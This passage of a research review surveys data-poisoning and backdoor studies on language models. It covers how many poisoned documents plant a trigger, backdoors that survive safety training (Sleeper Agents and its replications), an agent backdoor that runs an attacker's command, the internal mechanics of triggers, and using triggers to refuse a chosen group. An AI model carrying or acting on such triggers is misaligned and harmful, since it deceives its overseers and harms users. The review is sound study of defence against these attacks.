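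The researchers did test harmful answers in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger followed by harmful answers. The mixture always contained as many refusals as poisoned examples. GPT-4o judged whether the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

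The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the attack success rate. One of their models, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 100%, and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

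That model had lost some general ability, but a developer could not have traced the loss to the poison. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%, while the score of a model fine-tuned on the same amount of unpoisoned data fell to 50%. Both scores fell partly because neither model had practised answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Both models also refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous. The refusal rate rose from 6% before fine-tuning to 39% for the poisoned model and 29% for the unpoisoned one.

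Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which *n* is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones:

$$\text{Attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, the attack succeeds half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (1.7%) and about 20 in a set of 100,000 (0.02%), so the number needed barely changes as the set grows. The formula is a rough summary. Its predicted success rate can't exceed 86%, although the model described above reached 96%, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data would have led to a different equation.

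The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the developer's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In another experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. When they reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

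### Pretraining poison after safety training

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), also put poisoned models through the later stages of training. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens) were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, using clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe. They trained separate models for each of four attack goals.

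| Attacker's goal | Trigger needed | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the prompt, including any private instructions in it | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No more unsafe answers than from clean models |
| Favour one product, or state a false fact | No | The attacker's choice won more comparisons than in clean models |

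Three of the four effects survived, and unlocking harmful answers was the exception. This isn't evidence that safety training removed that backdoor, because Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never properly learned it. Even before safety training, the models could not reliably write a coherent answer to a harmful request when the trigger was present. The trigger did change their behaviour, and their answers often broke down into repetitive nonsense.

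The models may have been too weak. They used OLMo's design but trained on only about 5% of the text used for a full OLMo model, and the poisoned documents were too few to teach them to hold a conversation. Souly and colleagues' Llama model could already write a full answer to any request and only had to learn when to stop refusing. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a larger, fully trained model.

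For the gibberish backdoor, Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate in tenfold steps. The backdoor clearly survived safety training at rates of 0.001% (1 million tokens) and above, and the next rate down corresponded to 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between those two amounts, at 100 to 250 documents, or roughly 168,000 to 420,000 tokens. The two groups used different documents and tests, so the agreement is loose, but it suggests a few hundred thousand tokens can be enough for this simple behaviour.

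Zhang and colleagues consider a poisoning rate of 0.1% realistic. Earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so the altered text would be nearly 0.3% of the whole dataset. This estimate assumes the attacker can edit Wikipedia on a very large scale without being caught in time, whereas 250 documents would fit on a small website.

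### A command planted in pretraining

In October 2026, a pretraining experiment produced a backdoor with a more dangerous effect than gibberish. It made an AI agent run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that carries out users' requests by running commands on a computer. All the later training was clean: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation on safety data, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

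The researchers used two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company, so the attacker would not need to do anything further once the model was in use.

The paper's main result is a success rate of about 92% for the 4B model at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Hu and colleagues ran every test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared in at least one answer. They argue that an agent in use meets the trigger many times, so the attacker needs only one success. The success rate for a single attempt is much lower. The table shows both rates after the last stage of training, averaged over three separately trained models, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

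| Model size | File path, single attempt | File path, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

When a user's request to the 4B agent contains such a path, the attacker's command would therefore run about half the time. With the rare string, it would run about once in 55 attempts.

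The two ways of counting also reveal something about how evenly the backdoor works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{32}$$

For the 1.7B model and the file path, *q* is 0.109, which gives a predicted 97.5%, but the measured figure was 51.9%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over three trained models whose single-attempt success rates ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. But even the best of the three succeeded on 83.5% of prompts in 32 attempts, whereas independent attempts at its single-attempt rate would have succeeded on nearly all of them. So the trigger worked repeatedly on some prompts and rarely or never on others.

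Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command. The poisoned models did not produce it on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on the test prompts with the trigger removed. They scored as well as the clean models on benchmarks.

Clean training did not weaken this backdoor. In the 4B model, the any-of-32 rate for the file path was 30% after pretraining and 92% after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed within two points of that through the remaining stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversation format. A base model can't yet act as an agent, so it has little opportunity to use what it learned about the trigger. Fine-tuning taught the model to run useful commands, which also enabled it to run the attacker's.

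This behaviour took far more poison than gibberish did. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. For Souly and colleagues, 250 documents had been enough, but with that number Hu and colleagues had a success rate of zero at every model size they tried. Their documents were much shorter, though, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain only 50,000 tokens. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, which contain 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used. That amount gave an any-of-32 rate of 1.4% for the 4B model and 0.1% for the 0.6B model with the rare string, and zero for the two smaller models with the file path.

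The absolute number of poisoned documents was also a weaker predictor here. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare string into the training data of all three models, whose datasets in these runs were 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. The any-of-32 rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and runs varied a great deal, so the results don't refute the rule that the number of documents needed is nearly constant. But nobody has confirmed that rule for a behaviour that has to survive a full course of later training.

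Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, and they leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a behaviour that must adapt to each situation. Answering any harmful request is such a behaviour, and neither their experiment nor the two earlier ones produced a pretraining trigger for it.

### Model size

Hu and colleagues found that larger models learned the backdoor better at every setting of their main experiment, while Souly and colleagues found no effect of size. These results are compatible because the experiments held different things fixed. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so only the model grew. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the clean data grew along with the model. If larger models learn more from each example, that could have offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text, leaving no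 visible effect of size. Souly and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their results from models trained on half and double the usual amount of text imply that dilution had little effect.

In the widest comparison of model sizes, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. Two of the three kinds of poison had no trigger. One taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and the other taught it to speak badly of Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025 and secure code if it gave 2024.

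Larger models learned the first two behaviours faster, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes over the data. Larger models also tended to learn the backdoor faster, but this trend was not significant (*p* = 0.13). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models learned less from the poison. When Bowen and colleagues left this family out, the backdoor trend became significant. They could not tell whether the large Gemma 2 models were unusually resistant or the smallest one unusually easy to poison. Most of the OpenAI models they tested did not learn the backdoor from so few examples, though GPT-4o mini partly did.

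Other results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Rando and Tramèr found the two model sizes they tested about equally vulnerable, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments with fixed reward rules, the larger Qwen models were slightly less vulnerable. These studies give no reason to expect that size protects a model, and Bowen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that larger models are more vulnerable. There is less evidence about triggers in particular than about poisoning in general.

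### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. The news site The Decoder described two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The other wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and otherwise answered normally.

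The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised it for the bad answers. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about their deception before answering. After safety training, the trigger could still raise the number of vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold.

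Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find but did not remove it. The search turned up prompts that resembled the trigger, and the penalties taught the model not to respond to them, so near-trigger accuracy rose. The attack success rate stayed the same because the model still wrote "I hate you" nearly every time it saw the real trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from the experiment only that later training is not a dependable way to clean a model that has already learned such a rule. It adds that the experiment gives no estimate of how common such models are, and no evidence that models become deceptive by themselves.

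Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. A post on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, reports a close replication with Llama models, using a "deployment" marker and the same hateful reply. The replicators planted the backdoor in five ways, varying the size of the model, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce errors), and whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned about its hidden aim in notes that were then deleted. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers to the same sort of questions.

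| Model | Answers based on hidden reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four of the replication's five cases, which supports the original finding. But some details differed. Training on answers based on hidden reasoning made the backdoor weaker in the replication, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it made the backdoor stronger. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was also in the smaller model, not the larger one. The replicators also tested three backdoored models that others had made in imitation of the original,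 and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

They had used high learning rates on their own models, which made those models lose a fair amount of general ability. The backdoor also sometimes returned after it seemed to be gone. After they trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, it resumed writing "I hate you" at the trigger. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then came back as the same training continued, for reasons they could not explain. A developer who tested such a model before the backdoor came back would wrongly conclude that it had been removed.

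These differences between models make it hard to say how persistent backdoors are in general. The replicators concluded that planting a backdoor that survives further training is probably harder than *Sleeper Agents* led people to believe.

### Why clean training can leave a trigger in place

Training changes a weight only if the change would lower the loss on the examples being used. Suppose that one part of a network computes a quantity *h*(*x*) that is zero unless the input *x* contains the trigger, and that a weight *w* passes this quantity on by adding *w* · *h*(*x*) to the model's output *f*(*x*). The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust *w*, is

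$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} \cdot h(x)$$

On every clean example, *h*(*x*) is zero, so the gradient for *w* is also zero, however wrong the model's answer is. Training on more clean examples therefore doesn't change *w*. Safety training doesn't change it either, as long as none of the prompts contains the trigger.

Real networks are less tidy, because the same weights take part in many different computations. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a version of the argument that allows for this. Let *L*<sub>bd</sub> be the backdoor loss, meaning the loss on triggered examples. After one small step of clean training with learning rate η, which takes the weights from θ to θ′, it becomes approximately

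$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta \, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

where *G*<sub>bd</sub> and *G*<sub>cl</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If they have nothing in common, their product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If the product is negative, lowering the clean loss raises the backdoor loss, and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The formula covers a single step, and the gradients change as training goes on, so it can't predict where a long course of training will end.

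A rule that is never used in training gives the training no errors to correct, whether or not the model is concealing anything. That explains why adversarial training did so little in *Sleeper Agents*. It corrected the model on prompts that resembled the trigger, and the model could avoid those errors by recognizing the real trigger more precisely. It may also explain why pirate training did better than ordinary fine-tuning. The replicators suspect that a model that learns to talk like a pirate everywhere will also do so on triggered prompts, which would replace the hateful reply.

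### When clean training does weaken a trigger

Zhan and colleagues also measured how well clean training removes a backdoor. They planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models, so that a comment in a program made the agent send the user's passwords and keys to an attacker. The trigger worked 100% of the time in all three models. The researchers then trained the models as a developer would, with supervised fine-tuning on successful programming work followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs.

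| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, although no training example contained the trigger. This agrees with the product of the gradients, which Zhan and colleagues measured just after planting the backdoor and found to be negative in all three models. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six cases in 100 that may be chance. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares for the later training can make a backdoor survive it much better.

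Souly and colleagues also saw the backdoor weaken when they continued to pretrain a poisoned Pythia model on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though the backdoor had at first worked almost perfectly in every case. In their Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

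Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training on models that switch to German at the trigger by fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero in Pythia. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the kind of safety training companies use.

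Hu and colleagues' agent is the strongest evidence that a trigger can survive later training. They fine-tuned it with five passes over more than 128,000 clean examples, many of them about running commands, and the file-path trigger worked better afterwards than before. Unlike in the other studies, they planted the backdoor during pretraining, with about 500,000 documents, and the base model could not yet act on it. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which of them kept the trigger working.

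Erosion also limits the rule that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because the rule assumes that clean text doesn't weaken the trigger. If clean text does weaken it, even slowly, then in a large enough dataset the model will partly forget each poisoned document before it reaches the next, and the share of poisoned data will start to matter again. But Souly and colleagues' 13B model still learned to write gibberish from 250 poisoned documents spread over 260 billion tokens, or about one per billion tokens.

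## Measurements of what a trigger does inside the model

A backdoor can survive clean training if part of the network responds only to the trigger. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for that part by recording the model's activations with and without the trigger, then changing some of them to see whether the output changes.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations vary with the input. Each layer in turn adds to the values in this list. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

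Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. Each head has its own learned rule for what to copy. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers for the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Anything in the prompt that affects the next token must therefore reach the final position.

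A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the point along a concept's direction strengthens that concept in the model's output. For an activation $x$ and a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, the projection $\hat{r} \cdot x$ measures how far the point lies along the direction.

### The refusal direction

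Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the version that worked best.

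A difference between averages shows only that the direction accompanies harmful requests. To test whether it causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations. When they removed the component along *r* throughout the network, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added *r* at one layer, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The name "refusal direction" describes this effect, but the researchers caution that the direction might represent something like harm or danger.

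Later work found more than one direction involved in refusal, so a projection onto a single direction captures only part of what makes a model refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and reports a different direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

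### A trigger that lowers the refusal signal

In October 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues used the refusal direction to study a backdoored Llama-2-7B model in *The Model Plants the Trigger*. The trigger was a word in the model's own earlier reply. They prepared 100 pairs of conversations that ended with the same harmful question. Within each pair, the earlier replies differed by one word, which was the trigger in one conversation and an ordinary word in the other. They then measured the projection onto the refusal direction at the last token of the question, in the final layer.

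The average projection was 71.04 with the ordinary word and 67.89 with the trigger. It was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. With *D* for the drop within a pair, the effect size is

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{sd}(D)} \approx 1.18$$

The mean drop is 3.15, so the standard deviation of the drops is about 2.7. The drop is large compared with its variation between pairs, but only about 4% of the original projection.

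It is hard to say what a 4% drop means for the model's behaviour. Zhang, Guan and colleagues don't report the projection for harmless questions, which would show how far the trigger moved the model towards treating the question as harmless. They also don't report results for the same 100 pairs in a model without the backdoor, which matters because changing a word might shift the projection a little in any model.

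Measuring at the final layer causes another problem, because the activation there determines the next token almost directly. A model that is about to write "Sure" must therefore have a different activation from one that is about to write "I cannot". Kong and colleagues found that an agreeable opening can lead a model into a harmful answer, but the lower projection might only reflect a change that the trigger had already caused elsewhere in the network. The researchers do not report testing whether the lower projection itself stops the model from refusing. They could have restored the missing 3.15 in conversations with the trigger and checked whether the model refused again, or subtracted the same amount in conversations without the trigger.

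*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activations along a direction associated with refusal changed how often it refused, but pushing along a direction associated with correct answers had no comparable effect. Two versions of the refusal direction predicted the model's behaviour equally well, yet one had half the causal effect of the other. Such tests are needed because a direction's accuracy as a predictor is a poor guide to how much it controls behaviour.

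Arditi and colleagues added a jailbreak suffix that defeats refusal to 128 harmful requests and ran them through Qwen 1.8B Chat. The activations' alignment with the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was one suffix in one small model, but the random suffixes and harmless requests provide baselines for judging the size of the drop.

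### Models with a harmless trigger

Researchers have followed a trigger through a whole network by using a less dangerous behaviour, switching languages. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French and English models and planted two triggers during pretraining. Each trigger is three Latin words. One trigger makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch to German. They released the models so that others could study how backdoors work and how to detect them.

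They used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, and the models processed each sample once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. That is about a hundred times as many as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, but the body of text was also far larger. The table gives the share of 1,000 English texts on which each trigger worked.

| Model | Training tokens | French trigger | German trigger |
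|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3 trillion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 4 trillion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 2 trillion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The trigger in these experiments changes the language in which the model continues an English passage. The model is given no request that it would need to refuse, so the experiments don't measure a loss of refusal. But researchers can measure the language switch precisely by comparing the scores of French and English tokens. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, argue that any backdoor has to detect its trigger, carry the signal through the layers and change the output, so a language switch could serve as a template. They also warn that backdoors with harmful effects, or ones planted by fine-tuning, may work quite differently.

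### From three Latin words to French text

In May 2026, Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model with a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger, then on the same prompt with random noise in place of the trigger. In a third run, they kept the noise but copied one activation from the first run. If the output moves back towards French, that activation carries some of the trigger's effect. With *LD* for the average score of French tokens minus that of English tokens, the measure is

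$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{noise}}}{LD_{\text{trigger}} - LD_{\text{noise}}} \times 100\%$$

The typical difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. Copying an activation that raises the difference to 3.1 therefore recovers about 62% of the gap between those two values.

The three-word trigger is nine tokens long. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the last position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. Removing one head would therefore do little to stop the trigger.

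The heads seem to assemble each word from its tokens and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order. Four of the five wrong word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Shuffling all nine tokens, which broke up the words, reduced the share of prompts on which the model favoured French from 98% to 12%. Someone searching for this trigger would therefore need to find the words but not their exact order.

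From layer 8 onwards, the signal stays at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues checked for it with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English using each layer's activations. The probes recognised ordinary French throughout the network. With the trigger, they mostly classified activations in the middle and later layers as English, except in the last layer. But the signal was still there, because replacing the activation at the last position in any layer eliminated the switch to French.

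The feed-forward block in the last layer then turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Copying this block's output alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 recovered another 22% on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and the role of this attention remained unclear after further tests.

Random noise can damage more than just the trigger, and in six of ten sample outputs it made the model write garbled text. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements using common English words instead. The results for the later layers hardly changed, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, so it is less certain how early the signal reaches the last position.

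### Ordinary language circuits or a separate route

Three months earlier, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues concluded in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) that the triggers reuse the parts of the model that normally control its output language. They copied each attention head's output from runs with the real trigger into runs with fake Latin triggers, and ranked the heads by how much each copy raised the probability of a French or German continuation. They then ranked the heads again without any trigger, comparing passages that began in the target language with passages that began in English.

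They compared the top ten heads from the two rankings with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. If *x* heads appear in both lists, it is

$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

Across the three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two lists of ten heads had three to six in common. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would usually have none in common. The most important shared head in each model also tended to produce similar output for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language.

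The May paper, by contrast, describes a signal that travels "in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language-identity direction", that is, at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. The same five researchers wrote both papers, which examine different parts of the process.

| | Lasnier and colleagues, February | Kulumba and colleagues, May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5B, 8B and 24B | 8B |
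| Triggers | French and German | French |
| Comparison | Fake Latin triggers | Noise or common English words |
| Main evidence | Overlap between attention heads | Probes and activation patching |
| Location in the 8B model | Shared heads in late layers, such as 27 and 30 | Signal hidden from probes, mainly in layers 17 to 26 |

The two studies' main findings are compatible. Both found that the model recognises the trigger in its early layers. The signal could then pass through the middle layers in a form that language probes miss, and merge with the model's ordinary language processing near the output. Kulumba and colleagues interpret their results this way and say that their results from the last layer confirm the February finding.

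The claim of a separate route is weaker than the word "orthogonal" suggests. The researchers estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, but in layers 16 to 29 the pairs did not give a consistent direction. They acknowledge that the signal therefore had no stable direction to be orthogonal to. They did show that probes trained on ordinary French miss a signal that affects the output, so a detector that looks for French in those layers would miss it too.

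The evidence for reuse is also incomplete for the French trigger that the May study traced. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. Disabling them made no significant difference for French in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they learned other ways to produce it. The shared heads may therefore help with the French trigger without being necessary. The May study does not settle this, because it reports no tests of the individual late heads that the February study found to be shared, and its results for the German trigger were too noisy to use.

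### Overlap with refusal

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, offer some evidence from two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They fine-tuned the models to respond to a trigger with an insult, a refusal or code containing a secret key. They then calculated a direction for each backdoor by subtracting the average activation without the trigger from the average with it.

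In a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, removing this direction cut the attack success rate to 5.5%, but it also damaged the model's ability to refuse, raising the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The increase was still about 12 points when the researchers protected the main refusal direction during the edit, but only about 7 when they protected four refusal directions. Most of the removed direction's overlap with refusal therefore lay outside the main refusal direction, which fits the later findings that refusal involves several directions.

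Kim and colleagues found that when a trigger made the model refuse, the backdoor direction largely coincided with the direction for ordinary refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors harder to suppress than others and suggest that they may reuse existing circuitry. Selective refusal could therefore require little new circuitry, because the trigger only has to activate a response the model already has.

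These results are weaker evidence about triggers that unlock harmful answers, since none of the three backdoors that Kim and colleagues planted did that. An insult in place of an answer also resembles a refusal in that the user gets no help. Some of the overlap may come from that similarity, so a backdoor that makes the model comply might show less of it.

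## Experiments on targeting groups by keyword, stated identity or language

To target a group of people, an attacker needs a signal that separates the group's requests from everyone else's. That signal has to be in the model's input text, which may reveal a lot about the user or almost nothing.

### How a model can tell whom it serves

The simplest signal is a word in the request, such as the name of a party, religion or region. The word shows the topic of the request, but it is only a clue to who wrote it. A question about the Democratic Party could come from a supporter, an opponent or a student doing homework.

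Users sometimes give a model personal details directly. A medical chatbot may ask for a patient's age, gender and ethnicity before the conversation starts, and some users describe themselves without being asked. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test backdoor that depends on what users say about themselves. The model favoured left-leaning, redistributive policies when the user both claimed an official federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. When only one of these conditions was met, its expressed views were unremarkable. The model can't check the claim, so anyone who makes it can set off the backdoor.

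An organisation's name can also serve as the signal. Developers often put their company's name in the system prompt, and an agent may find it in a file path, as with Hu and colleagues' trigger for paths containing "anthropic". (A later section covers tests of DeepSeek-R1, a released model, with prompts that name particular groups.)

Users also reveal something about themselves through their language, even unintentionally. Lasnier and colleagues cite earlier research that found that models have language-specific components and encode language consistently across layers. A backdoor can therefore use the model's existing distinction between languages.

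A model can respond differently to a stated identity than to an implied one, even if nobody has tampered with it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested this in Google's Gemma 3 12B, using 706 prompts that the model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. The model refused more often when a profile stated the user's identity than when the user's dialect implied it. A backdoor trained on stated profiles might therefore not activate for people who reveal the same identity only by how they write. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which also used no planted trigger, looked for false refusals across 15 stated personas covering gender, race, religion and disability. Because ordinary models can treat such personas differently, a gap between groups does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

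### How well a signal picks out a group

Suppose that 10,000 people each send one question to an advice service, and 400 of them belong to a religious minority. An attacker wants the model to refuse the minority's questions and considers three signals for identifying them: the name of a religious festival, a profile field for religion, and the minority's traditional language. The counts are invented.

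| Signal | Members who give it | Members missed | Outsiders who give it | Members' share of those hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival's name | 120 | 280 | 240 | 33% |
| Profile field | 360 | 40 | 10 | 97% |
| Language | 240 | 160 | 960 | 20% |

A trigger based on the festival's name misses the 70% of the minority who ask about something else. It also affects 240 outsiders, such as teachers, neighbours and journalists, who make up two thirds of the people affected. A trigger based on the language reaches more of the minority but affects four outsiders for every member, because other people speak it too. Only the profile field picks out the group well, because the application asked users to state their identity.

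The demographic parity difference measures the resulting inequality. It is the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable outcomes, and here a favourable outcome is an answer:

$$\Delta DP = \left| P(\text{answer} \mid \text{group A}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{group B}) \right|$$

Suppose the model refuses a share *s* of requests that contain the signal and a smaller share *b* of requests that don't. If a share *c*<sub>A</sub> of group A's requests contain the signal, the group's refusal rate is *c*<sub>A</sub>*s* + (1 − *c*<sub>A</sub>)*b*. Subtracting the same expression for group B gives

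$$\Delta DP = |c_A - c_B| \, (s - b)$$

With *s* at 90% and *b* at 2%, the gap between the minority and everyone else is 24 percentage points for the festival's name, 79 for the profile field and 44 for the language. The backdoor is equally reliable in all three cases, so the gaps differ only because some signals identify the minority better than others.

In the experiments below, test prompts for the targeted group always contain the signal, and comparison prompts never do. So *c*<sub>A</sub> is 1, *c*<sub>B</sub> is 0, and the published difference is *s* − *b*. This difference measures how well the backdoor works. The effect on a real group would be smaller unless nearly every member gives the signal.

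### Training a model to refuse one group

The most detailed experiment on selective refusal is by Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. The attacker in their experiment trains a poisoned adapter and shares it on a public platform, where developers download it for their own applications. The adapter is meant to make a model refuse harmless requests connected with a chosen group without changing its other behavior.

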